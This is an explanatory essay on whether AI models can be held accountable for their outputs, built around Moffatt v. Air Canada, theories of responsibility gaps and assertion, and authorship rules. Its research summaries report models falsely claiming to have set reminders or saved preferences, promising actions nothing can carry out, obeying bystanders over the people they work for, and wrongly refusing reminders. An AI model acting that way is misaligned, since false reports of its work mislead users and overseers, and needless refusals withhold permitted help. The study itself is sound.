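# Accountability for AI outputs: whether a model can bear responsibility, and what records and enforceable obligations would require

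## What does accountability require, and why is an AI output a hard case?

Accountability for AI outputs concerns who must explain what an artificial intelligence system produces, who may judge the explanation, and who bears the consequences when the output does harm. An output is anything the system produces, including statements, documents, code, and actions such as booking a flight. Most of the recent debate is about large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a piece of writing from very large collections of text, and the chatbots and assistants that companies build from them. People ask these systems for medical, legal and financial advice, and increasingly leave whole tasks to them. Someone who gets bad advice from a model often doesn't know whom to ask about it or what action to threaten, whereas with a human professional they would have a rough idea of both.

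The standard example has become *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's support chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply also linked to another part of the site, which said that the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but the airline declined to pay it.

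In February 2023, after Moffatt sent in a screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference. Before the tribunal, it argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. The phrase is Rivers's interpretation, but commentators often attribute it to the airline. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, a briefing on US state bills, does so. Air Canada gave no reasons for its view, so it is hard to know how far it would have taken the idea.

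Rivers answered that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to make its statements accurate and had not taken it. For this negligent misrepresentation it had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. MultiState describes bills in several US states that would make companies liable for misleading output from their customer-service bots and that reject the separate-entity argument. In South Africa, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still used Moffatt as its reference case. The chatbot may not have used a language model, however. Air Canada never disclosed what kind it ran, and a simple scripted program could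 have produced the same reply.

### The steps of an accountability relation

Scholars use the word "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. A narrower definition has spread from the study of public administration into writing about AI. Mark Bovens proposed it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) for the officials and agencies of the European Union. Under this definition, an actor is accountable to a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist, when the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the explanation and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

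Accountability requires an explanation to a specific forum, so transparency alone does not qualify. A company can publish a great deal about its chatbot without anyone being entitled to cross-examine the company. Control does not qualify either, because orders and financial incentives steer conduct without requiring anybody to justify it. A company that retrains a model to correct its behavior has controlled it in this sense. Bovens also argues that being held to account, unlike merely handing over information, must involve at least the possibility of consequences. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get wrongs put right even though they cannot formally punish anyone.

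Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes the same idea as a chain for AI. Someone delegates a task to the system. Later a forum requests an explanation and receives a response. The two sides debate it, and the forum judges and, if necessary, sanctions. If the judgment is incomplete, the forum can go back for more information. Kun ends the chain with an update to the AI, a step that most accounts leave out or fold into the sanction. Kun includes it because he treats reward and punishment as tools for protecting users from the next failure. Kun is less settled about who the actor is. In the chapter's definition, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI, but in the diagram of the chain, the response comes from the AI. The choice of actor matters a good deal, as the Moffatt case shows when each candidate is put in that role in turn.

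| Step | The chatbot as actor | Air Canada as actor |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Moffatt could have typed another question, but the chatbot had no duty to reply | Moffatt wrote to the airline, then filed a claim |
| Explanation | None; the tribunal had a screenshot of the reply | Thin; the airline pointed to the correct rule elsewhere on its site |
| Debate | None; the chatbot was not a party | Months of emails, then written submissions |
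| Judgment | No separate conduct to judge, since the chatbot was part of the website | The airline failed to take reasonable care |
| Consequence | None; the order did not touch it | An order to pay $812.02 |
| Correction | Only the airline could make one | The airline wrote that it had noted the issue; the tribunal ordered no change |

Even the airline's account was incomplete. Air Canada did not explain why customers should trust one part of its site over another, produce the contract terms it relied on, or offer evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. An adjudicator may assume that a party who withholds evidence without a good explanation does so because the evidence would hurt its case. Rivers applied that assumption to the missing fare evidence and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight before taxes and charges. The assumption works as a penalty because the airline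 had something to lose by staying silent.

The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot produced the false sentence. It could find the airline careless because two parts of the airline's website contradicted each other. Moffatt got compensation, but the tribunal never learned what caused the error or whether the airline had fixed it. By Bovens's test this was accountability, though a rather limited form of it.

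The definition allows software to take part in the earlier steps. Cranefield and Oren imagine an earthquake-relief operation in which a supply robot arrives hours late. A human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map when it ran into an obstacle. The robot cites a rule that permits such requests only when the existing map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator accepts this explanation and lowers the threshold to one hour for every robot. The exchange includes a request, an explanation, some debate, a judgment and a correction, but the robot itself loses nothing.

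### Five relations that "responsible" can cover

AI outputs are a hard case partly because the word "accountability" covers several different relations, and a chatbot, its maker and the company that runs it may each have some of these relations but not others.

- To cause something is to make a difference to whether it happens. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Dubnick: a bus passenger who leaves the seat between two strangers empty may be a cause of their marriage, and owes nobody an account of it.
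- Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. As Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, sets out the usual conditions, it takes some control over the event and some ability to predict it. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure causes the crash without deserving blame.
- Answerability means being properly open to a demand for one's reasons. A doctor is answerable for a prescription even when it was the right one.
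- Accountability is the whole relation with a forum, consequences included. Elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, and failure could lead to trial, exile or death.
- Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. An employer may have to pay for the damage a careless delivery driver does, however well it chose and trained the driver.

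In these terms, the chatbot's reply was a cause of Moffatt's purchase, and Air Canada was liable for the reply. Theories of moral responsibility differ on whether anything other than a human being or a company could be morally responsible for such a reply.

### What stands behind an output

Suppose an airline today uses a language model to answer questions on its help page, and a customer receives the same false sentence about refunds. Tracing the sentence to its source requires knowing the parts of the system.

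At the bottom are the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, often many billions of them. The developer, which is the company that trains the model, sets them by adjusting them again and again until the model predicts its training text well, and then usually trains it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, give the core operation as a conditional probability:

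P(next token | all tokens so far, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure then picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. An answer of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) lists this variation among the obstacles to treating a model as one stable agent. It also makes complaints harder to support, since a customer who repeats the question to show the error may get the correct rule.

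The text that goes into this calculation includes much more than the customer's question. The deployer, which is the company using the model (here the airline), writes a system prompt containing standing instructions on tone, forbidden topics and so on, which the customer normally does not see. Software may also search the airline's files and add passages that look relevant, known as retrieved documents. In *AI as a constituted system*, Nabben followed one organisation as it connected a ready-made model to its internal knowledge system in roughly this way, through a chat interface. Nabben also counts the social and institutional arrangements around the model as parts of the system.

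With tools, the system can look up a booking, issue a refund or send an email as well as write text. A system that pursues a task through many such steps, with little human approval of each, is an agent. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* notes that institutions ordinarily assign responsibility at identifiable decision points, but an agent can merge several of those points into one continuous run, so that a person sees the result only when it is too late to intervene.

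A customer deals with both an instance and a product. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own conversation or task, and the same weights can serve many conversations at once. The product consists of everything under the brand name, which is the chat window, the filters, any stored customer profile, and whichever model the company currently uses. The company can replace the model without changing the name.

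The false sentence about refunds has several possible origins. The weights may reflect another airline's policy. The search may have retrieved an old version of the rules, or the system prompt may have included an instruction to be encouraging about refunds. A tool may have returned the wrong fare class, or sampling may have picked an unlikely word. The developer controls the weights, and the airline controls most of the rest, perhaps through a contractor. Bovens describes this predicament in government offices as the problem of many hands, where outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a decision. A forum can get around it by treating the organisation as a single actor and leaving it to assign blame internally. Rivers did this with Air Canada, which was easy because only one company's name was on the website. When a separate developer is involved, a forum has to choose between the companies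 or divide the burden.

The volume of AI outputs also makes accountability difficult. Moffatt's case concerned a single conversation, and the ruling came fifteen months after the chatbot's reply. According to the Stanford Law School essay, another AI output costs very little to produce, but accountability generally requires someone to attend to the particular case. The essay's example is a claim-review system at the US health insurer Cigna, which reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches at an average of 1.2 seconds each, while patients who objected had to go through an appeal process.

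### Authorship, memory and obligation

Holding the company accountable does not settle whether the model itself could ever be the accountable actor. Some critics argue that it could not, because it lacks persistent authorship, institutional memory and enforceable obligations.

Persistent authorship means that the words belong to a lasting speaker. If a named employee signs a letter about refunds, the customer can return a month later and ask that employee to defend or withdraw it. The critics find no such speaker in a model. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces the problem to the core model, which keeps no internal state between calls, so any identity it shows has to be rebuilt each time from the text it is given. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) adds that a persona can persist merely because the surrounding infrastructure stores it.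 Natangelo (2025) proposes a test for whether a model stays the same interlocutor across gaps in time, with criteria that include memory, steady goals and the ability to correct itself.

Institutional memory is a kept history that shapes later conduct. If every employee who dealt with Moffatt had left Air Canada before the hearing, the airline would still have had the emails and the note about updating the chatbot. Long Finance's *AI And Institutional Alzheimers*, an essay about financial firms, describes the central item in such a memory as a lasting record of what the institution accepted, who accepted it, and under what authority. Real institutions fall short of this; Bovens writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Bertina and Shakeri's objection to models is that the core model does not accumulate experience from past conversations. They grant that a deployed product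 may store those conversations and feed them back in, but they argue that this history belongs to the surrounding infrastructure.

An enforceable obligation is a duty whose bearer suffers a consequence for failing to meet it. Ordinary speech creates duties. As Löhr points out, a person who makes a promise or a statement owes something to the hearer, who is entitled to complain if the promise is broken or the statement is false. AI assistants produce such sentences too. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that AI agents cannot keep, counts as a commitment any promise, offer or pledge to do something after the assistant has handed control back to the user. "I'll remind you tomorrow" would count, whether or not any program is going to run tomorrow, but "I can help you set reminders" does not, because it only describes an ability. A human assistant who promised a reminder and forgot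 would risk a reputation or a job. In an essay quoted by MIT News, the MIT professor Deb Roy argues that such penalties presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". Air Canada did face an enforceable obligation, since it was ordered to pay Moffatt within fourteen days, and if it did not, Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court.

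## Can a model be responsible for what it says?

The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not have to consider whether a chatbot could be to blame. Philosophers who consider this question usually start with conditions they first worked out for humans. A morally responsible person needs some control and knowledge, and the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. The person must also be a fit target of blame, meaning roughly that blaming them makes sense and is fair.

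These conditions are harder to meet on some theories than on others. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses a common version, which requires the agent to know the particular facts, decide freely, and have alternatives to choose from. Matthias takes his notion of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who require less than the word "freely" might suggest. They hold that the process behind an action must be the agent's own and respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason to act differently would at least sometimes have led to a different action. A fully deterministic machine could in principle meet this requirement.

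### Control, knowledge, reasons and blame

The argument that models lack control over what they say starts from how they produce text. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) ties responsibility to authorship and free will. It argues that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", which a system that generates text by predicting probable next tokens cannot have. Sampling itself seems a weak reason to deny agency, though. An engineer can switch off the randomness so that the model always outputs its most probable token, and nobody would say that the model had then started to choose. The more important questions are what makes one token more probable than another and whether anything in that computation works like an intention.

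*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) suggests that some of a model's internal states may play part of the role that intentions play in guiding action. It cites experiments by Todd and colleagues on "function vectors", which are patterns of internal activity that represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital. By altering these patterns, the researchers could start or interrupt the task across many texts. However, the user's prompt normally determines which task the model takes up, so the model's control is mostly over how to do the task and much less over whether to do it.

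The evidence about knowledge is similarly mixed. Marks and Tegmark studied two Llama models and found directions in their internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers warn against calling such states beliefs, but the states at least influence the output.

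Models often lack more mundane knowledge about their own situation. *Empty Commitments* tested four fairly small models on 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." In the barest setup, where the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of replies failed: 37.2% promised something that nothing in the system could carry out, and another 8.7% reported an action that had never happened, such as setting a reminder. The true rate may be lower, because the automatic checker flagged some replies that human annotators accepted. After discounting those false alarms, the researchers estimated that at least 31.5% of replies failed.

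The researchers then added a few sentences to the system prompt, telling each model that it ran only when the user wrote, could not contact anyone, and did not remember past conversations. Failures fell to 25.0%. Ignorance therefore explains much of the problem, but in a quarter of replies the models had the relevant facts and still failed, which looks more like a weakness in responding to reasons. A more direct instruction, never to promise a later action without scheduling it, removed most of the failures in this setup. But the same kind of instruction made the models more cautious without making them much better at judging when caution was needed. When they did have a scheduling tool, wrongful refusals to set reminders rose by 8.8 percentage points.

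Stronger models do better. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies in the barest setup and 1.7% once it had the facts, although it also judged the replies. A weakness that is shrinking this quickly would be a poor basis for a general argument about machines.

Keeping a promise also requires some sense of who has authority over it. If Ana asks an assistant to post a report on Friday, Ana can release the assistant from its promise, but a passing colleague cannot. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in simulated workplace chats with scripted replies. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had made them to released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they were released. Nearly all the models resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. Giving models an explicit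 rule about who may release a promise corrected the excessive deference, so a deployer can fix at least part of the problem.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, makes this sort of test a criterion for commitment to a goal. A system is committed if it can keep performing as well as its resources allow by changing its cognitive strategy when its internal constraints change. The strength of the commitment depends on which constraints make it fail. For example, with less room to reason, an assistant strongly committed to accuracy might find a shorter way to check a refund rule, while a less committed assistant would guess. Fleig-Goldstein argues that AI systems with strong enough commitments to the relevant norms can be accountable agents. The proposal is attractive because experiments could settle whether a given system qualifies, but a system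 could have nothing to lose even if it passed every such test.

Many philosophers think having something at stake matters for being a fit target of blame. Peter Strawson, whom Matthias cites, tied responsibility to reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Resenting a person makes sense partly because the person can feel guilty, make amends, and suffer from a damaged relationship. Users' anger at chatbots doesn't show that blame is fitting, since people get angry at printers too. There is little reason so far to think a current model has anything comparable at stake, though nobody can quite rule it out.

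### Three kinds of responsibility

A model might meet some of these conditions and fail others, so a single yes or no isn't very informative. Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996). An action is attributable to an agent when it reveals something about the agent's character or values. An agent is accountable when others may fairly make demands of it and respond to its failures with blame or sanctions. David Shoemaker (2011) argued for a further kind, answerability, in which the agent acted on a judgment about reasons and others can ask what that judgment was. Watson's accountability is narrower than the relation with a forum that Bovens describes, because it requires that the blame be deserved. Königs notes in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that some philosophers reject these divisions and think one concept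 of responsibility covers all the cases.

Attributability is the easiest of these for a model to meet. If a model flatters its users across thousands of conversations, it makes sense to call the model itself sycophantic. The tendency came from training, but people get many of their tendencies from their upbringing, and others still attribute those tendencies to them. Answerability is less clear. A model will give reasons for nearly any output on request, but these are of little use unless they helped produce the output, and whether they did is a factual question about how models work. Accountability in Watson's sense is the hardest, since it seems to need someone to whom blame or a sanction could matter.

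### The responsibility gap

If the model is not a fit target of blame, one would expect the blame to pass to a person. Matthias argued that with learning machines it may not reach anyone. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and had control.
2. With ordinary machines, the operating manual settles who had control. The operator is responsible when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not.
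3. A learning machine changes its own rules during operation, so the manufacturer cannot predict its behavior and the operator does not control it either.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, then, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society is unlikely to give such machines up.

One of Matthias's examples is an office elevator that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since it was installed. No one can call the error a manufacturing flaw either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

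This argument fits language models imperfectly. Most run with fixed weights after release, so the model on an airline's help page has not changed itself through use. Matthias's other argument applies better. People cannot directly read what a neural network has learned and can only infer it from the network's behavior. A developer can test a model on many thousands of questions and still not foresee its answer to the next one.

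Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers a weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they do not control a system designed to decide for itself. The commanding officer ordered the deployment but did not choose the target. The weapon chose it, but punishing a machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow adds a premise from the ethics of war, that someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war, and concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. His conclusion depends heavily on this premise, which does not obviously apply to bad advice about refunds.

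Königs objects that people who believe in a responsibility gap have not explained when it occurs. He defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what a system did because the system was autonomous. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is plainly to blame because she did not take reasonable care. So is someone who knows that the risk is high and goes ahead anyway. A real gap would therefore have to involve people who took due care, but such people are often blameless when a conventional machine causes harm too, so it is hard to say what autonomy adds.

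Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In their view, either no one is to blame for a harm, or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who shaped the machine. They think people should worry instead about whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), also denies the gap, but on the grounds that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technological entities. Practices do expand, but it's less clear what an injured person would gain if this one expanded to include machines. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and proposes separating problems of knowledge from problems of control.

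Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would be fairly harmless if they did exist. The two worries he takes most seriously are that gaps would encourage harmful behavior and that they would violate the rules of conduct in war, but he rejects both. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "gap". Königs accepts that some authors define a gap as a problem, and says that in their sense his view would be that gaps do not exist.

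Königs separates blame from a moral duty to compensate, much as the law can impose liability without blame. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Payment may be most of what matters to someone in Moffatt's position, but a person whose relative died after following bad medical advice might well want more.

Most of this debate treats human beings as the only serious candidates for blame, but people already hold corporations responsible, even though a corporation has no feelings of its own. Christian List compares AI systems with corporations in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In earlier work, he and Philip Pettit argued that it is reasonable to hold a group responsible when it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. If that is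 enough for a company, a machine that met the same conditions should qualify too. The comparison is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that responsibility requires a human mind. But a company contains people who can feel shame, lose their jobs and rewrite its procedures, and it owns property that a court can take. Software has none of this unless the law or its owners supply it.

### Does a model assert or promise anything?

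When a chatbot tells a customer that refunds are available after travel, it seems to have made a claim and taken on the duty to the hearer that normally comes with one. Löhr argues that people can make sense of their dealings with chatbots only if they attribute such speech acts to the chatbots themselves. That leaves a choice between broadening the notion of responsibility and concluding that chatbots do not really speak.

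Whether models make assertions depends a good deal on what assertion is. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into four groups, which define it by its norms, its effects, its causes, or the commitments that come with it. A model easily satisfies a definition by effects, since people form beliefs from its output all the time. Definitions by norms or commitments are harder to satisfy, because it is unclear what it would take for a machine to follow a norm or be bound by one. These definitions also matter more for accountability, since a forum needs a norm or commitment to hold the speaker to.

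Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, defend a demanding view of this kind. To be capable of assertion, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents that deal with it must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first test. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that the model then still fails the test of sanctions. Williams and Bayne set out the conditions that sanctioning involves on this view:

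- The people who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility. Users can do this with a chatbot.
- The speaker is sensitive to their doing so. Some chatbots may qualify, because human ratings of their answers shape them during training.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Current chatbots fail here, according to Butlin and Viebahn, because there is little reason to think that they are conscious or care about anything.

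To show why the last condition is needed, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to its own poor record, but it still doesn't seem to assert that it is 20 degrees outside, and pressing the button doesn't punish it. The example is convincing, but the argument depends heavily on the idea of a machine's interests, which Butlin and Viebahn do not fully define. Someone who thought that a trained goal was enough to give a machine an interest could accept their whole argument and reach the opposite conclusion about chatbots.

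Williams and Bayne prefer to treat assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day has not quite asserted anything, but is on the way to being able to. Williams and Bayne call chatbots "proto-assertors" because they also have part of the ability: they defend their statements against challenges, give explanations, and withdraw claims when shown to be wrong. This seems right as an account of the abilities involved, but it helps less with accountability. A model can half understand a refund policy, but it is hard to see how it could have half an obligation to honor it. Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote for the opposing view, think that promising and asserting do not come in degrees.

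Another approach assigns the speech to someone else. Philip Nickel (2013) compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the store for flour. The girl does the talking, but her father is responsible for the request. Nickel argues that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all". This matches how the tribunal treated Air Canada, which had put the chatbot on its own website to speak to its own customers. It works less well when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about history or a rash, because no person or company has a view for the chatbot to pass on. Williams and Bayne add that a spokesperson with real freedom to interpret a principal also makes assertions about what the principal thinks, so the original question remains for any chatbot that does more than read out a script.

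*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that when a person converses with a language model, only the person enforces correctness, only human beings bear accountability, and an output has practical standing only if people take it up. Better models would not change this, on Fenoglio's account, because undertaking a commitment means occupying a position among others who can challenge what one says, impose sanctions, and withdraw one's entitlement to say it. Such a position is not an ability, so no test of a model's abilities could show that it has one. Much of this is persuasive as a description of the present. On this account, the exclusion is also less permanent than it may appear, since people confer standing and could perhaps confer it on machines. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so.

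Other writers are more concerned with the people who read or hear AI outputs. *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in *The Atlantic* (Roy, 2026), warns that people are quietly learning to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". This prediction about culture would take years to test, but Roy's practical proposal is easier to assess. In an interview, *Q&A* (Dizikes, 2026), Roy argues that someone should be answerable for every piece of text in public life, whether or not AI helped to write it. Governments that invite public comments on a policy, for instance, now receive realistic comments that no person stands behind. Roy's center at MIT uses AI to find themes in recorded group discussions, but lets the participants check and override the results at each key step. People can then answer for the words, though this doesn't settle whether the model asserted them.

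In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) ties accountability to the grounds for a statement. Suppose a citizen asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that the chatbot may answer with a flat yes or no only if there is a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Such a certificate would be difficult to produce for most questions in politics or medicine, so a chatbot that followed the rule would often have to hedge. Still, a citizen could challenge the certificate without first working out who or what had made the statement.

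### Authorship as a practical test

Scientific journals have had to turn some of these positions into rules. According to Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires an author to meet all four of its criteria: contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, draft or review its intellectual content, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an influential standards body for academic publishing, excludes AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. According to Miller, in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*, COPE also has legal reasons, since authors must declare conflicts of interest and manage copyright agreements. *Nature* followed COPE, and asks researchers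 to disclose their use of a model in the methods section without naming it as an author.

Levy agrees that models cannot answer for a paper but doubts that many human authors can either. In a large medical study, the person who analyses the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and perhaps no one understands the whole project well enough to vouch for it. Levy sees three options. Journals could drop accountability as a criterion for authorship, but might then have to admit models as authors. They could enforce the ICMJE's criteria strictly, which would exclude models and many researchers, and might leave some papers with no author. Or they could make each author accountable only for their own contribution.

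The last option looks the most workable. An editor with a question about the statistics mainly needs someone who can answer it, and nearly everyone who now counts as an author still would. Levy thinks models would remain excluded because they cannot take responsibility even for their own part, but he gives little argument for this, and Miller disputes it.

Miller argues that a model that can make a real scientific contribution can also take responsibility for it. A language model produces only language, so a model that makes such a contribution must be using language, which means following rules. In Wittgenstein's account, which Miller adopts, an agent can follow rules only if it can also get them systematically wrong. Models do make false statements, and Miller denies that these are just programmers' bugs, because they come from training, not from code that someone wrote. On this reading,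 taking responsibility as an author means being able to improve in response to such failures. Miller also points to the ICMJE's original principles, which asked authors to defend their content, concede errors publicly and explain them; chatbots readily produce defences and apologies.

Miller calls this a minimalist notion of normativity, and it may be too minimal to support responsibility, since the self-calibrating thermometer can also be systematically wrong and then improve. Miller argues that models already face social sanctions because their false statements do reputational and economic damage, but the economic damage falls on the company that sells the model. Miller's better point, taken from Jenkins and Lin, is that journals accept dead authors, who cannot answer for anything. But a dead author usually has a living co-author whom the editor can write to, and a paper by a model alone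 would have no such person.

Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers ran in October 2025, required each paper to have an AI system as its first author. Listing an AI as an author helps readers understand how the work was done, but it gives an editor no one new to question when a result turns out to be wrong.

Even in mathematics, where an accountable author might seem least necessary, someone has to answer for the paper. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, anyone can run the checking program to confirm every step. The proof then carries something very like Jülich's certificate, and nobody needs to trust the author about whether the conclusion follows. But the program checks only the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the theorem the paper announces and whether earlier work deserves some of the credit,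 and has to correct the paper if either judgment was mistaken. In a clinical trial, the author has much more to answer for, because readers have no program to check whether the researchers collected the data honestly.

### What owning a mistake could amount to

Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and at least one of these uses the language of responsibility. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, as an ethically mature adult would.

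Within a single conversation, a model can admit an error, give the correct rule, reverse an action if it has the tools, and tell the user where to complain. A model that reliably did these things would make it easier for people to hold the company to account, even if nobody deserved blame. But it could not pay for the loss, and an apology in a private chat falls well short of the public correction that the ICMJE's original principles required.

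Learning from the mistake is harder, because the model depends on the product's stored history or later training for any lasting change. The small models in *Empty Commitments* were especially unreliable here. When users asked them to remember something for next time and they had no memory tool, 82.0% of replies failed. Even with a tool for saving information, they falsely claimed to have saved a preference in 10.4% of replies.

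## Which thing would be held to account when a model can be copied, changed and deleted?

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund rule, apologises, and says it will do better next time. By the following month, the airline may have switched to a newer model, rewritten the system prompt and deleted the conversation, while keeping the chatbot's name. Anyone who wanted to hold the chatbot to its apology would first have to decide what had apologised. We can usually identify a person by their body, but we can't identify an AI system by its hardware, because even a single conversation can jump between chips in different parts of the world (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

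That leaves at least six candidates, which fare quite differently when someone updates, copies or switches off the system.

| Candidate | What persists | What an update changes | When someone copies it | When someone shuts it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, while anyone stores them | Everything; the result is a new set | The copies are identical | Nothing is lost if a copy remains |
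| Instance | One conversation or task | Usually nothing; the next one starts on the new model | Two instances share a past, then diverge | It ends, perhaps leaving a transcript |
| Persona | A name and a manner | Its character, sometimes overnight | Many users meet it at once | Users lose it even if the weights survive |
| Agent with memory files | Notes and goals across sessions | New weights read the old notes | Two agents have the same history | It can resume if the files survive |
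| Group of agents | A shared task | One member at a time | The group grows, or splits | The other members may carry on |
| Product | A brand, its customer records and a company | Any part, including the model | The same company still runs it | The company remains and can be sued |

The weights are the easiest to identify, because they are a file and an engineer can check whether two copies match. If an error about refunds came from training, every copy has it, so the weights are a sensible place to look for a defect. The case for holding them responsible is less convincing, since the same weights can run a careful medical assistant or a scam, depending on the instructions. Arbel and colleagues think that the unit with a coherent set of goals may include memory, context or a swarm of helpers as well as the weights.

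The instance wrote the false sentence, but it has often ended by the time anyone complains. Copying makes it even harder to trace. An engineer can copy the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far, and after a full copy two instances have an equal claim to be the original. Whether they count as one agent may depend on their goals. Someone whose goal is to climb Kilimanjaro doesn't achieve it when a friend climbs it. Similarly, copies of an assistant are separate agents if each one's goal is to be the one that helps, but they can stand in for one another if the goal is for the user to get help from any source.

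The persona is what users think they are talking to. Bertina and Shakeri separate the speaker that users experience from any technical agent with lasting goals, and from whoever bears legal or professional duties. A human counsellor is all three. In a chatbot, interface design and model behavior produce the caring speaker on the screen, which matches no single technical or legal entity. Changing a persona can still do harm. Bertina and Shakeri cite research on Replika, a companion chatbot, whose users reported intense feelings of loss when company policies or technical changes altered or ended the relationship. These users had reason to complain, but the persona could hardly answer their complaint, because it was what they had lost.

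An agent with memory files lasts longer, but all its parts can be replaced over time, like the planks of the ship of Theseus. It may start on one version of Claude and later receive new weights, a different system prompt and months of new notes. Nobody has a principled way to say when it stopped being the agent that made the mistake.

Companies change just as thoroughly, but the law treats a company as the same entity even after all of its managers, staff and shareholders have left, because lawmakers chose to define companies that way. A product gets most of its continuity from the company behind it, and the product is also the only candidate that gives people an address for complaints.

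### Memory and retirement

Within a conversation, a model can use whatever fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Anything it seems to remember from earlier conversations comes from the product's stored chats and user profiles. A company may also have databases of complaints and test results that the model never receives. So an assistant can have a customer's preference for window seats on file but no access to the complaints forty other customers made about the same refund rule.

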